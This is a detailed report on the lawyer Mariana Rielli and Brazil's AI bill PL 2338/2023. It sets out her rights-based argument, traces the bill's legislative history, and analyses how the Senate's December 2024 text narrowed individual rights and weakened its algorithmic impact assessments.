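# Mariana Rielli on rights-based AI regulation and Brazil's AI bill

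## Who Mariana Rielli is and how Brazil's AI bill came about

Mariana Rielli is a Brazilian human-rights lawyer. From July 2023 to July 2026 she was one of the directors of Data Privacy Brasil, a civil-society organisation that has worked on Brazil's general AI bill since before the bill was drafted. She mainly argues that an AI law should give enforceable rights to everyone an AI system affects, however harmless the system looks, and should use the level of risk only to decide what further duties its makers and users have.

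The claim combines two approaches to regulation. Rights-based regulation gives everyone affected by an AI system enforceable rights, whatever the system's risk level. Risk-based regulation imposes duties that increase with the system's risk. The bill at the centre of her work, PL 2338/2023 ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"), contains both. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

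### Career

Rielli has a law degree from the University of São Paulo and has worked for nonprofits since 2014. According to her Data Privacy Brasil biography, she advised on research and advocacy at the Brazilian branch of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, before joining Data Privacy Brasil in March 2019. There she led the Privacy and Data Protection Observatory project, then coordinated projects and institutional development. By 2021 she was one of two heads of projects, who according to Data Privacy Brasil (2022) made decisions jointly with the two directors. She became the third director in 2023.

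Many pages still list her as co-director, including Tech Policy Press' contributor profile, *Mariana Rielli*, which also describes her as a master's student in philosophy at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She has since finished the degree, which focused on data and digital societies, and in July 2026 she left the executive post for a seat on the organisation's Members' Council. Bruno Bioni, a co-founder, chairs that council, and Rafael Zanatta, the third of the former co-directors, is now executive director.

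### Data Privacy Brasil and its money

Data Privacy Brasil began in 2018 as a school for people who handle personal data at work. A research association grew out of it around the end of 2019, and the two merged in 2026. The school has trained more than 6,000 professionals and run courses for the national data protection authority. The association does research, takes part in court cases and lobbies Congress. It belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (Rights in the Network Coalition), an alliance of Brazilian digital-rights organisations, and in 2026 it gained consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council.

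Data Privacy Brasil asks for duties on technology companies, so it matters who funds it. It reported a budget of about R$2.8 million for 2022 and R$3.8 million for 2023 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2024). International nonprofits supplied 83.9% of the two years' income, Brazilian nonprofits 9.5% and companies 6.6%, down from 21% earlier. Its statutes cap company donations at 30% of revenue, and independent reviewers examine gifts above R$200,000. Its main funders for 2023 included the Ford Foundation, Luminate, the National Endowment for Democracy and Google. The Ford Foundation's grant records list $353,000 for April 2022 to March 2025 and $255,000 for the following year.

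Google's presence on that list is awkward in the year the bill reached the Senate, but all companies together supplied only 6.6% of the funding, so it would be hard to argue that industry bought the organisation's position. The organisation depends more on foreign philanthropy, which is fair to know about people who speak for the interests of the Global South. The three shares add up to 100% without course fees, so they evidently cover the association and leave out the school's earnings.

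### Whose view is whose

Rielli has published little under her own name, while her organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, has published a lot, so it is easy to credit her with things other people wrote. Her remarks at the World Trade Organization's Public Forum in September 2023 are hers alone. The fullest statement on the bill that carries her name is *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), which goes through the text that a Senate committee had just approved. For the idea of risk regulation, it quotes a 2023 study by Bioni, Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, which Rielli did not sign. Data Privacy Brasil has also issued papers in its own name, such as *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a submission to the Chamber committee now handling the bill. As a director, Rielli shares responsibility for such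 papers, but they are weak evidence of what she personally thinks. This report therefore uses "Rielli" for what she said or signed alone, "Zanatta and Rielli" for what they signed together, and "Data Privacy Brasil" for the organisation's positions.

### The law Brazil already had

Congress had partly regulated automated decisions before it turned to AI. The LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, gives people rights over the use of their data. According to Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, these include a right to oppose abusive processing and a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The ANPD, which enforces the law, dates from 2020. A provisional measure of September 2025 turned it into a regulatory agency, as Miola (2025), one of its directors, recorded in *Voto nº 49/2025/DIR-IM/CD*. In August 2026 it fined TikTok R$153.7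 million for failures in protecting the data of children and adolescents (ANPD, 2026). The Senate's text of the AI bill would make the ANPD the coordinator of AI supervision, working alongside the regulators of telecoms, health, aviation and banking.

Consumer law also had some force. The consumer group IDEC sued ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, which Garrote wrote at New York University, reports that the case ended in a fine of R$500,000. Cases like this explain why people worried throughout the next stage of the debate that a weak AI law could be worse than none, if companies could invoke it instead of the stronger rules already in force.

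### PL 21/2020 and its critics

The weak law the critics had in mind was PL 21/2020, which Eduardo Bismarck, a federal deputy, introduced in February 2020 with 16 articles modelled on the OECD's principles for AI. According to Figueira and colleagues, Bismarck was concerned with workers, productivity and the state's readiness to use AI, while Luisa Canziani, who became the bill's rapporteur (the member who reports on a bill and rewrites it) in March 2021, was concerned with legal certainty and investment. Her version left the definition of high-risk and forbidden uses to later rules or self-regulation. The Chamber approved the rewritten text on 29 September 2021, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021). The Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law 21/2020* (2020) includes among its foundations the encouragement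 of self-regulation through codes of conduct and the freedom of business models. Each sector's regulator would deal with AI in its own field. The text contained no specific obligations or sanctions for companies that build or use AI.

There was a serious case for writing the law this way. Brazil's 2014 internet law, the *Marco Civil da Internet*, had relied largely on principles, and Carlos Affonso Souza, Fabro Steibel and Ronaldo Lemos, scholars who wrote about it, argued that a statute aimed at a specific technology goes out of date as soon as the technology changes. Their argument is strong against rules that name a technique but weaker against duties that apply to a particular use, because someone denied a welfare payment by a computer needs to be told why, whichever technique was used.

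Data Privacy Brasil criticised PL 21/2020 in a technical note of September 2021. It argued that the ethical frameworks and voluntary codes governments had favoured until then had failed, partly because they treated harm as an individual matter that people could avoid by choosing differently in the market, and partly because nobody could enforce them (Data Privacy Brasil, 2021). A statute was supposed to solve the enforcement problem, but the bill, like the codes, had too many principles and too few rules that an authority could apply to anyone. The organisation conceded that strict command-and-control regulation had also proved insufficient and that principles are useful while institutions are still learning what to require, so it asked for a mixture of the two.

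Although the paper complained of too many principles, its proposed amendments were still mostly principles, but they came with specific duties. One amendment would have added a principle of precaution, requiring an assessment of a system during its development and before its use. As an uncertain risk became a clearer threat to fundamental rights, the operator would have had less discretion and needed more safeguards, and in the gravest cases the use would no longer have been legitimate. The assessment would have relied on a human-rights impact report and on public deliberation that included the people likely to be affected. A principle of prevention would have required the operator to keep testing and auditing the system after launch.

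Rielli's link to the note is indirect, because the school and the association submitted it in their own names after Bioni had spoken at a hearing of the Chamber's science and technology committee. Garrote's account that the bill passed the Chamber without public hearings therefore cannot be quite right. The note's central point is that principles with little binding force leave a regulatory model fragile. It cites for this an earlier submission on Brazil's national AI strategy, which Bioni, Zanatta and Rielli signed together in 2020, so Rielli had endorsed the premise before the organisation used it to criticise PL 21/2020. The note's reach is also limited because it quotes and criticises the articles of Bismarck's original text, while the version the Chamber approved later that month was Canziani's, which went further towards self-regulation.

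### The Commission of Jurists

In early 2022, instead of voting on the Chamber's bill, the Senate appointed a Commission of Jurists, a panel of eighteen legal experts, to write an alternative. Accounts differ on why. *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a 2026 case study by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, credits public pressure, including from the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. The coalition later petitioned, wrote to lawmakers and sent the Commission its own proposals. Figueira and colleagues say that jurists with close ties to Brazil's highest courts blocked the bill's quick passage. The two explanations are compatible, but the second deserves some weight because Zanatta, a leader of one of the campaigning organisations, co-wrote it and had good reason to credit the campaign instead.

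Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the Commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor and data protection scholar, was its rapporteur. The members came from the ANPD, the bar association, public universities and independent research centres. Sources differ on when the Commission started. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023) gives February 2022, and others give March or April. The Commission heard Brazilian and foreign specialists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, took written proposals from the public and delivered its report in December 2022.

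The Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected to the panel's narrow membership. None of the eighteen members was Black or Indigenous, even though the people arrested through police use of facial recognition in Brazil had been overwhelmingly Black. The Commission invited a more diverse group to testify at its hearings, which answers part of the complaint, but testifying did not give them a role in the drafting.

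Bioni was the one member from Data Privacy Brasil. The organisation's report for 2022 and 2023 records his appointment, the OECD's *Digital Ministerial* speaker page lists him as a member, and Zanatta and Rielli credit him with the organisation's contribution to the draft. Rielli had a senior post there at the time and may well have discussed the text with him, but it would be a mistake to call her one of the bill's drafters.

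The Commission's draft departed from PL 21/2020 on almost every point critics had raised. It borrowed the idea of grading duties by risk from the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. It also gave people rights that apply to any AI system, stronger rights where a system significantly affects them, and administrative and judicial ways to enforce them. Mendes and Kira present these rights and their enforcement as Brazil's own contribution and reject the view that the bill simply copies Europe. They have an interest in saying so, since Mendes steered the drafting, but Garrote, who was not on the panel, describes the combination of risk and rights in much the same way and traces it to a Brazilian habit of building regulation around individual and collective rights. The Commission discussed a complete ban on police use of facial recognition in public places but settled for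 a moratorium until Congress passed a specific law.

### From draft to Senate vote

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the Commission's text as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. In August the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to consider it alongside the rival proposals, including PL 21/2020. In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed an alternative version that left out the chapters on governance and the rights of affected people, as well as algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented analyses of how a system affects fundamental rights. The committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, kept the Commission's basic structure through a year of negotiations with industry, unions and artists, though the bill lost some of its protections in the process.

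The CTIA approved Gomes's version on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate followed on 10 December. Zanatta and Rielli wrote their analysis between the two votes, so it describes the committee's text. Their analysis is also a guide to the Senate's text, which differs by only one wording change, in Article 44. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's passage, shows this change and lists four senators who voted against.

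The same decision archived PL 21/2020 and six other AI bills. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor whom CIVICUS interviewed for its 2026 study, nonetheless spoke of both PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023 as still pending. That is procedurally wrong, but her point was that people are still pressing for a law based on principles. PL 2338/2023 went next to the Chamber, which had approved a bill of that kind in 2021.

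## Rights as the floor, risk as the adjustment

Rielli explained what she means by rights-based regulation on 14 September 2023, in a session on trade agreements at the World Trade Organization's Public Forum. Her remarks about the Brazilian proposal concern the bill as filed in May 2023. The Senate later passed a version that differs in ways important to her argument.

Someone in the audience asked what the practical difference was between rights-based and risk-based rules. Her reply, in the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Unveiling Trade Secrets*, is a few sentences of unrehearsed speech, but it contains a complete argument:

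1. Risk is likelihood times impact.
2. Under a risk-based law, duties begin only once someone has identified a concrete risk.
3. Some effects of AI are almost certain to happen, but nobody considers them extreme, so the companies behind them face weak requirements or none.
4. A rights-based law gives people a right to transparency about every AI system, and they can go to court over it.
5. Risk still counts, but only for how much a company owes and whether it owes it before, during or after the system's use.

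Earlier in the session, she had said that the Brazilian proposal "does not adopt a risk-based model". She said its baseline comes from the constitution, which protects personal data as a fundamental right, and from provisions on autonomy and self-determination. An automatically generated summary on the same web page misstates her position by likening Brazil's bill to Europe's risk-based one, so the transcript is more reliable.

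Another panellist, Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, answered the same question by saying that companies should have to prove in advance that an AI system respects workers' rights, as drug makers must do for medicines. Under risk-based rules, a worker fired by an AI system would have to suspect the system, convince a union representative, find a lawyer and get a court to open a case before anyone could inspect the software. Data Privacy Brasil's *The intersection between AI regulation in the South and digital trade clauses*, a recap of the session, merges the two answers, but Rielli asked for less than James did. She wanted a right to demand information and to sue for it, and she did not specify the timing.

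### Where moderate harms escape

Multiplying likelihood by impact does not support her conclusion. In a hypothetical case, one system has a 90% chance of causing a harm of size 1, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing a harm of size 100. The likely, moderate harm scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the unlikely, severe one scores 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. A regulator who followed the formula would rank the likely harm nine times higher and would have no reason to ignore it.

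The likely harm is left out only if the law adds something to the formula. The law might set a severity threshold, so that harms below size 50 don't count, however often they happen. Or it could apply duties only to a fixed list of uses, so that no duties apply to a system whose use nobody thought to include. Rielli's complaint that "the impact is not considered extreme" fits the threshold case. Her objection to laws of this kind is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the formula.

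Brazil's bill is partly risk-based. Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023), in *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, describe the usual risk-based arrangement as a pyramid, with a few banned uses at the top, high-risk uses subject to heavy duties in the middle, and everything else at the bottom. The bill as filed banned systems that manipulate people subliminally into harming themselves, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, and general "social scoring" by public authorities. It listed fourteen high-risk purposes, among them hiring, credit rating, welfare eligibility, medical diagnosis and border control. The Senate's text has twelve high-risk uses and more bans. For instance, it bans predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, which the original bill listed as high-risk.

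Under the 2023 text, the supervising authority could add a use to the high-risk list if it met any one of nine criteria. One was large scale, judged by the number of people affected, duration and frequency, so uses that caused frequent, moderate harms could qualify. Zanatta and Rielli describe the Senate's text as limiting high-risk uses to those where the likelihood *and* severity of harm are significant. If a regulator reads that "and" strictly, the hypothetical harm of size 1 is too minor to qualify, even though it is nearly certain to happen. That reading would leave the gap Rielli complained of in 2023 in a text she supported in 2024.

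Social media recommendation systems are perhaps the closest real match to the invented example, because they have small effects on enormous numbers of people. A draft from late 2024 classed AI in internet applications as high-risk. Gomes took it off the list in his supplementary report of 3 December, *Complementação de Voto*, because he found the category too generic and wanted to protect freedom of expression.

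Something Rielli said later in the same session offers a better argument for a floor. She said that most people do not know automated systems are making decisions about them and cannot trace the effects back to those systems. She did not connect this with her second premise, but the two are related. Before a regulator can identify a concrete risk, somebody has to notice a harm and work out where it came from. People who never learn that a system handled their case have no reason to complain about it, so the regulator never learns of the harm. On this view, risk regulation cannot work without a universal right to information.

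The way companies classify their systems is another reason to have rights that apply at every risk level. Under the bill as filed, developers rated their own systems, as Privacy + Security Academy's *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted, but every system had to undergo this preliminary assessment. Developers had to keep a record even when the answer was "not high-risk", and the authority could overrule them. By December 2024 the assessment had gone from a compulsory procedure to a good practice, as Gomes described it. A company that doesn't want to know its system's risk level can now skip the assessment. Rights that apply regardless of that level give people some protection in such cases, provided the rights are substantial.

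### How much of the floor survived

The bill that Senado Federal published in 2023 listed six rights. The Senate's text still includes all six but changes who holds them.

| Right | Bill as filed, May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everyone, before use: that the process is automated, what the system does, who operates it, what kinds of personal data it uses | Everyone: that they are dealing with an AI system (cybersecurity systems exempt) |
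| Privacy and data protection | Everyone | Everyone |
| Non-discrimination | Everyone | Everyone, if the discrimination is "unlawful or abusive" |
| Explanation | Everyone affected, within 15 days, extendable once | Only for high-risk systems, within a reasonable time |
| Contesting a decision | Anyone it affects legally or significantly | Only for high-risk systems |
| Human review | Anyone it affects legally or significantly, unless provably impossible | Only for high-risk systems |

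Both texts let people enforce the rights before the authorities or in court, alone or collectively, so Rielli's promise that "you can litigate" held. A mid-2024 Federal Senate committee report records that some amendments that year sought to delete or limit that route, but these failed.

The Senate's version weakens the right to an explanation most. The filed bill would have let anyone affected by any AI system ask for the logic behind a decision, the data used and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight each carried. The Senate's version limits this right to high-risk systems and lets companies withhold what they regard as trade secrets, an exception absent from the filed bill's article on explanation. All three rights that apply to high-risk systems also depend on "the state of the art", meaning the technical means reasonably available. A company with an opaque model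 could argue that nobody yet knows how to explain its outputs, although it would still have to take effective and proportional measures.

The right to contest a decision changed less obviously. In the 2023 bill, people had this right if the decision affected them legally or in some other significant way. Now they have it only if the system is listed as high-risk. In mid-2024 the committee was still discussing these rights for systems with relevant legal effects as well as high-risk ones, but by December only high-risk systems qualified. A decision can therefore have serious consequences for someone who has no right under the bill to contest it.

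Even the right to non-discrimination is narrower in the Senate's text than in the filed bill. Under the filed bill, a neutral-looking criterion that put a group at a disadvantage counted as indirect discrimination unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. Under the Senate's definition, it counts only if the criterion is itself abusive or unlawful, so it falls to the affected group to show that something was wrong with the criterion rather than to the company to justify the disadvantage. In September 2023, Rielli had singled out the treatment of indirect discrimination as a strong and deliberate feature of the Brazilian proposal, a response to the country's history of racism and inequality. Zanatta and Rielli quote the new definition in their 2024 article without mentioning the change.

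The floor of rights Rielli described has been reduced to a right to know that an AI system is involved, plus protections that mostly depend on other laws. People have a right to know why the system decided as it did only if its use is on the high-risk list.

### A refused benefit and a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a welfare benefit, and a scoring system rejects her application because an old record shows a job she no longer has. Under the 2023 text, she would have learned before the assessment that it was automated, what sort of data it used and what part humans played. After the refusal, she could have asked for a free explanation and received it within fifteen days, or thirty in a complex case. The explanation would have shown her the outdated record, and she could then have had it corrected, contested the refusal and asked for a human official to review the decision. The welfare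 office would also have had to hold a public consultation before using the system.

Under the Senate's text she is almost as well protected, because welfare eligibility is still on the high-risk list. She learns that an AI system is involved, and she can ask for an explanation, contest the refusal and request human review. She may wait longer, since the authority has not yet set the deadlines, and the supplier may refuse to reveal how the score works. But she can probably find the outdated record and get it fixed.

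Now suppose a bank refuses her a loan because of the same record. Credit rating was on the high-risk list in 2023 but is not on the list that Zanatta and Rielli give for the final text. Unless a regulator adds it, or decides that a loan is an essential private service, the bill entitles her only to know that the bank used AI, to have her data protected and to be free from unlawful discrimination. She would have to rely on the LGPD for an explanation.

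This comparison is awkward for Rielli because her most striking example of harm is the Dutch welfare scandal, and in welfare cases nearly all the protection comes from the high-risk tier. A risk-based law with a good list of high-risk uses would have protected the first applicant just as well. The case for universal rights rests on people like the second applicant, who suffer ordinary losses in areas the legislators left off the list, and the Senate's text adds little protection for them.

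### Is the bill rights-based at all?

Many readers have classed the bill as risk-based. CIPL (2024), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, praised its drafters for centring it "on a risk-based approach". Bioni and colleagues, who are also colleagues of Rielli, called it the Brazilian bill closest to the international trend towards risk-based rules, and wrote of a "difficult conciliation" between risk and rights. The bill's own justification describes it as both a regulation based on risk and a regulatory model founded on rights. Rielli's statement that Brazil had not adopted a risk-based model was therefore too strong even in 2023. The rest of her description, that rights come first and risk modulates them, fits the filed text well. Its liability rules, for example, would have given everyone some protection, and more where the risk was high. Makers and users of high-risk systems would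 have had to pay for damage regardless of fault, while for other systems the law would have presumed fault and left the company to disprove it.

By December 2024 her organisation was welcoming the risk-based approach outright. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) listed the survival of that approach among the reasons to support the bill, and Zanatta and Rielli called risk regulation "a central component of AI governance" a few days later. Rielli's opponents had changed, which explains the apparent reversal. At the WTO she was contrasting Brazil with Europe, but in 2024 she and Zanatta were answering companies that had wanted a law of principles with no risk rules at all. Defenders of rights and defenders of risk tiers could both oppose that position. Their verdict that the legislation "remains protective of fundamental rights"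 is harder to account for, because their article never mentions that the right to explanation had once applied to everyone. They may have accepted the loss to get a law through the Senate, or they may have thought the remaining protections were enough, but they don't indicate which in the article.

The contrast with Europe is also weaker now than when Rielli spoke, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Bird & Bird's *Reading Version of the Current Draft of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), dated six weeks before the session, includes the protection of fundamental rights in the first recital of its explanatory preamble. The final text from the Council of the EU (2024) also presents common rules for high-risk systems as a way to protect those rights. Nobody can bring a claim in court based on a purpose stated in a preamble, so she had a point. But the European Parliament had already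 voted in June 2023 to add a right to an explanation, and Article 86 of the final Act grants one to people affected, legally or in a similarly significant way, by a decision based on a listed high-risk system.

The Act also imposes duties below the high-risk tier. The commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes transparency rules for chatbots and for synthetic images, sound and text. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and lets people demand human intervention. Since Brazil has the LGPD, the fair comparison is between the Act and the GDPR together and Brazil's AI bill and the LGPD together. The two pairs now look rather alike. Both AI texts tie explanation to high-risk uses. Brazil's is still broader in one respect, because its right to information covers dealings with nearly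 any AI system, while the European rule applies to particular kinds.

### Cost and use

Giving everyone a right imposes some cost on every company. ITS Rio (2024), the Rio de Janeiro technology institute that Ronaldo Lemos directs, complained that the draft then before the Senate did nothing for competition or jobs. It proposed rebuilding the text around competition, risk control and innovation, with more help for small firms and startups. The objection about cost is strong against the 2023 floor of rights. A two-person startup with a recipe app would have had fifteen days to explain its data and criteria to any user who asked why it had suggested a recipe. The filed bill let the authority set easier conditions for small firms, but they would still have had a duty to explain.

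The Senate's text mostly removes the problem, but it does so by leaving few rights in the floor. The startup would not have to provide explanations for such an app, and even for high-risk systems the authority can set simpler procedures for small companies. The startup's main remaining duties to everyone are to give notice with a standard icon and to meet privacy and anti-discrimination requirements that other laws already largely impose.

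People may also never use the rights they have, and some of the best evidence comes from Rielli's own organisation. In comments on a Brazilian guide for AI users, Data Privacy Brasil (2026) pointed out that people cannot ask for a review of an automated decision unless they know it was automated, which is often hard to tell when a digital bank refuses credit or a job platform rejects a candidate. It also criticised the guide for describing rights but offering few concrete ways to exercise them. In its 2025 submission to the Chamber, the organisation admitted that the LGPD's right to object to data processing works poorly and had done little to stop X, LinkedIn and Meta from training AI on their users' data by default. It proposed adding another universal right to the bill, the right to object to the use of personal data for AI training. It is unclear why this right would work better than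 the old one against the same companies.

Individuals need not act alone. At the WTO, Rielli stressed collective redress, which has worked in Brazil before. IDEC won its case over an advertising system on the São Paulo metro without each passenger having to complain. But that system was in public view. To challenge a bank's credit model, a consumer group would first have to find out how the model treats people, and the Senate's universal right to information would tell the bank's customers only that the model exists.

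## Algorithmic impact assessment and the dispute with industry

The algorithmic impact assessment is the bill's main tool for finding out how a system affects people, and it applies only to high-risk systems. Whoever puts such a system on the market has to work out what it could do to people's rights, act against the likely harm and publish the conclusions. Zanatta and Rielli call the assessment "a key legal tool" for transparency and preventing damage, but they don't explain how it would achieve either.

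Bioni and colleagues had given a fuller theory of these assessments a year earlier, in a study Rielli did not write. They argue that an assessment makes a company accountable when outsiders can read at least one version, the people at risk take part, and it covers both social rights such as work and individual rights such as privacy. They point to Brazilian environmental law, where impact studies can include public hearings. The underlying worry is that a company assessing its own product in private has little reason to find fault with it.

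### From self-assessment to publication

Data Privacy Brasil reproduced the Senate's articles on assessment in its 2025 submission to the Chamber. Together with Zanatta and Rielli's account of publication, they give this procedure:

1. Before launch, a developer or deployer may carry out a preliminary assessment, a short self-assessment of the system's risk level. A company that does so gets credit for good practice and may receive priority when it seeks a conformity assessment.
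2. If the company skips this step, the regulator for its sector can still demand it. The ANPD can also reclassify a system, after hearing the company, and order a full impact assessment.
3. If the system or its use is high-risk, the developer or deployer that puts it on the market must complete an impact assessment first. How much each has to do depends on its role.
4. The assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures against harm and how well those measures work.
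5. The developer shares its assessments with the sector's regulator, under rules that the authorities have yet to write.
6. The conclusions become public, except for trade and industrial secrets.
7. The company keeps the assessment up to date for as long as the system is in use, and revises it at least whenever the system changes significantly. If a serious and unexpected risk appears, the company must immediately tell the regulator and the other companies involved and, where necessary, the people affected.

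Most everyday software would not reach the third step. Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing news outlet, listed virtual assistants, translation tools and customer-service systems as likely low-risk systems.

The LGPD already provides for a data protection impact report, which companies may prepare together with the algorithmic impact assessment. The LGPD report describes how an organisation handles personal data and the resulting risks. The AI assessment examines a system's effects on any fundamental right, so it also covers software that controls a city's water supply and may hold no personal data. The ANPD recommends writing the data protection report before processing starts, whereas the AI bill requires prior assessment for high-risk systems. The LGPD also has no general rule requiring organisations to publish the report's conclusions.

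### A hiring system

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the company has to assess the tool before selling it, whether or not it did the preliminary assessment. It trained the tool on ten years of hiring records, and its engineers notice that the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. In the assessment, the company has to record this risk, any benefits to applicants' rights, the remedy (perhaps removing employment gaps from the data) and whether the remedy worked.

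The company then shares the assessment with a regulator. Banks and airlines have their own regulators but supermarkets don't, so a supermarket's assessment would presumably go to the ANPD. Zanatta and Rielli say the ANPD would make the rules for otherwise unregulated activities.

The supermarket chain knows things the developer cannot, such as who applies for its jobs and how much its managers trust the ranking. It can ask the developer for the information it needs for its own assessment, though the developer may withhold trade secrets. But it isn't clear that the chain has to do an assessment. Article 25 places the duty on a developer or deployer that introduces a system or puts it into circulation on the market, and a company that only uses a tool could argue that it has done neither. The article also requires only the developer to share assessments with the regulator. If regulators accepted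 the chain's argument, nobody would have to assess the tool where it is used to reject applicants.

The chain would still have duties after launch. If it found that the tool was rejecting almost everyone from one poor district, it would have to tell the regulator and the developer at once.

### What companies may choose and withhold

Zanatta and Rielli mention, without objecting, that companies may design their own method as long as it covers the minimum. That minimum requires so little that two developers could check identical tools in different ways and both say they had evaluated the risks. If a hiring tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, a developer that compares the two rates will see that women are half as likely to be shortlisted. Another developer might check only whether recruiters agreed with the tool's choices, find that they agreed with nine in ten, and never notice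 the gap.

Data Privacy Brasil argued in 2025 that vague rules on impact assessments are bad for companies too. A company acting in good faith could be penalised because the authorities later judged its method inadequate. Sectors whose regulators were slow to write rules would also come under real supervision later than others. Two paragraphs of Article 25 make both the ANPD and the sector regulators responsible for setting the assessment criteria. The organisation asked that the ANPD write the general rules first and that the law require four stages: preparation, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring. Developers would have to record their test results, with special attention to discrimination.

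The organisation complained that the bill's first version had no adequate method. This is odd, because Article 24 of the bill as filed in 2023 had the same four stages as the organisation's proposal and nearly the same list of contents, so the proposal mostly restores what the Senate cut. The new list also skips from item (c) to item (e) and omits the severity of the harm, apparently by mistake.

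Secrecy limits the assessment's value to outsiders. Only the conclusions have to be public, so a company could publish "we found a risk of bias and reduced it" without the figures behind it. Companies have good reasons to keep the exact workings of a ranking secret, since applicants could game it and competitors could copy it, but neither reason applies to the shortlisting rates for men and women. How much outsiders can learn will depend largely on whether the future regulation treats such figures as part of the conclusions.

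### Whether affected people take part

Public participation is where the Senate's text falls furthest short of what Bioni and colleagues wanted. The text lets the authorities decide when the public must be involved and when a simplified procedure is enough. In his report of 28 November 2024, Gomes explained that participation would come after a system's launch. People could then object to the system, but they would have no say in whether a company launched it or what it tested beforehand.

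Data Privacy Brasil asked the Chamber to reverse the default and make participation compulsory unless the ANPD, working with the sector regulators, waived or simplified it. People affected by high-risk systems would have a right to take part, either directly or through civil-society organisations, and companies would have to invite vulnerable groups.

This would be easier to arrange for some systems than for others. The environmental comparison works well for a welfare system because the ministry knows who receives the benefit, just as the people living near a dam can be identified. A hiring tool sold to a hundred employers affects people who don't yet know they will apply for a job. Unions can speak for existing staff about software that monitors or dismisses them, but it is less clear that they represent applicants. Someone would have to choose which organisations speak for applicants,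 and Data Privacy Brasil doesn't say in its proposal who that would be.

### How the Senate text got weaker

Senator Marcos Pontes's draft of December 2023 would have removed the assessment. Mendes and Kira found this surprising even for a business-friendly text, because they regard assessments as the foundation of any risk-based law, which has to match duties to risks.

Gomes kept the assessment in his text, but companies pressed for lighter rules. In September 2024 his committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. According to Senado Federal, the speakers were a lawyer for the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), a vice-president of a Washington technology trade association, representatives of CIPL and ITS Rio, and a lawyer who teaches at a law school. None of them represented a union or a digital-rights coalition, though the committee had held many other hearings.

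Gomes made the larger changes on 28 November. He rejected an amendment to delete the preliminary assessment because he considered it important for classifying risk, but in the same report he made it optional. He also removed large scale from the criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list, arguing that most AI systems train on large volumes of data. In the filed bill, however, that criterion referred to the scale of a system's effects on people, not the size of its training data. Its removal is a particular setback for Rielli's case because it was the clearest way to classify systems that cause frequent, moderate harms as high-risk.

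Workers lost the most from Gomes's changes. Zanatta and Rielli write that he removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments at CNI's request. In his own explanation, Gomes cites senators' amendments and does not mention CNI. One of these amendments, from Senator Izalci Lucas, would have deleted several worker protections, apparently including the entry that makes recruitment high-risk. Gomes rejected it in one version of his report, along with four amendments that would have strengthened workers' protection. In a later version from the same day, he partly accepted all five and described the result as a guideline on training. This does not prove that CNI asked for the cuts, but CNI was lobbying. Brasil de Fato reported that pressure from CNI and technology companies, along with resistance from the right, had kept the committee from voting on Gomes's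 report.

In early December, Gomes made further concessions, this time on online speech. The changes removed risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria for classifying new uses as high-risk, and left the regulation of content moderation and recommendation to a separate law. Brasil de Fato attributes the cuts on information integrity to requests from the opposition. One of its interviewees thought the change to the criteria might make little difference, because information integrity remains among the law's foundations. But regulators can't use that foundation to classify a system, so it is much like the principles Data Privacy Brasil had criticised in PL 21/2020.

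Gomes also dropped a duty on developers of generative AI to look for and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before selling their systems. This was probably the more serious loss. Bioni and colleagues had warned in 2023 that generative systems are hard to fit into risk-based laws because one system serves many purposes, some of them unpredictable. A general chatbot, for example, has no single use to put on a high-risk list. The text still addresses general-purpose systems that pose "systemic risk", but the dropped duty would have covered every commercial developer of generative AI.

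### Industry's case

Some business groups were open to a law. In its study of the Senate text, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complains that the lack of specific rules creates legal uncertainty. It wants clear regulation that promotes innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights.

Senators made the more specific objections. Marcos Rogério wanted to remove the worker protections, arguing that they would create "excessive bureaucracy" and could slow the adoption of AI. Esperidião Amin, in an amendment published by Senado Federal, objected that the bill counted people affected only indirectly. He proposed counting only those who had suffered direct and significant harm. He was right that a developer cannot list everyone its product might indirectly affect. But his definition would not work for an assessment done before launch, when nobody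 has been harmed yet and the company is supposed to find out who might be.

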